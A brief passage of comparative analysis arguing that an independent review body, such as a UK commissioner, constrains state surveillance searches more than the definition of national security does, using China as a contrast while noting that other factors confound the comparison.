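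The review body limits the original search more than the definition of national security does. If China adopted the EU court's description, the same officials would still decide whether their own search met it. A UK commissioner would still have to ask whether the search was necessary and proportionate, even under China's definition. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review body, because China also lacks independent courts, a free press and competitive elections. Adding a commissioner there would change little if the Party could dismiss them.
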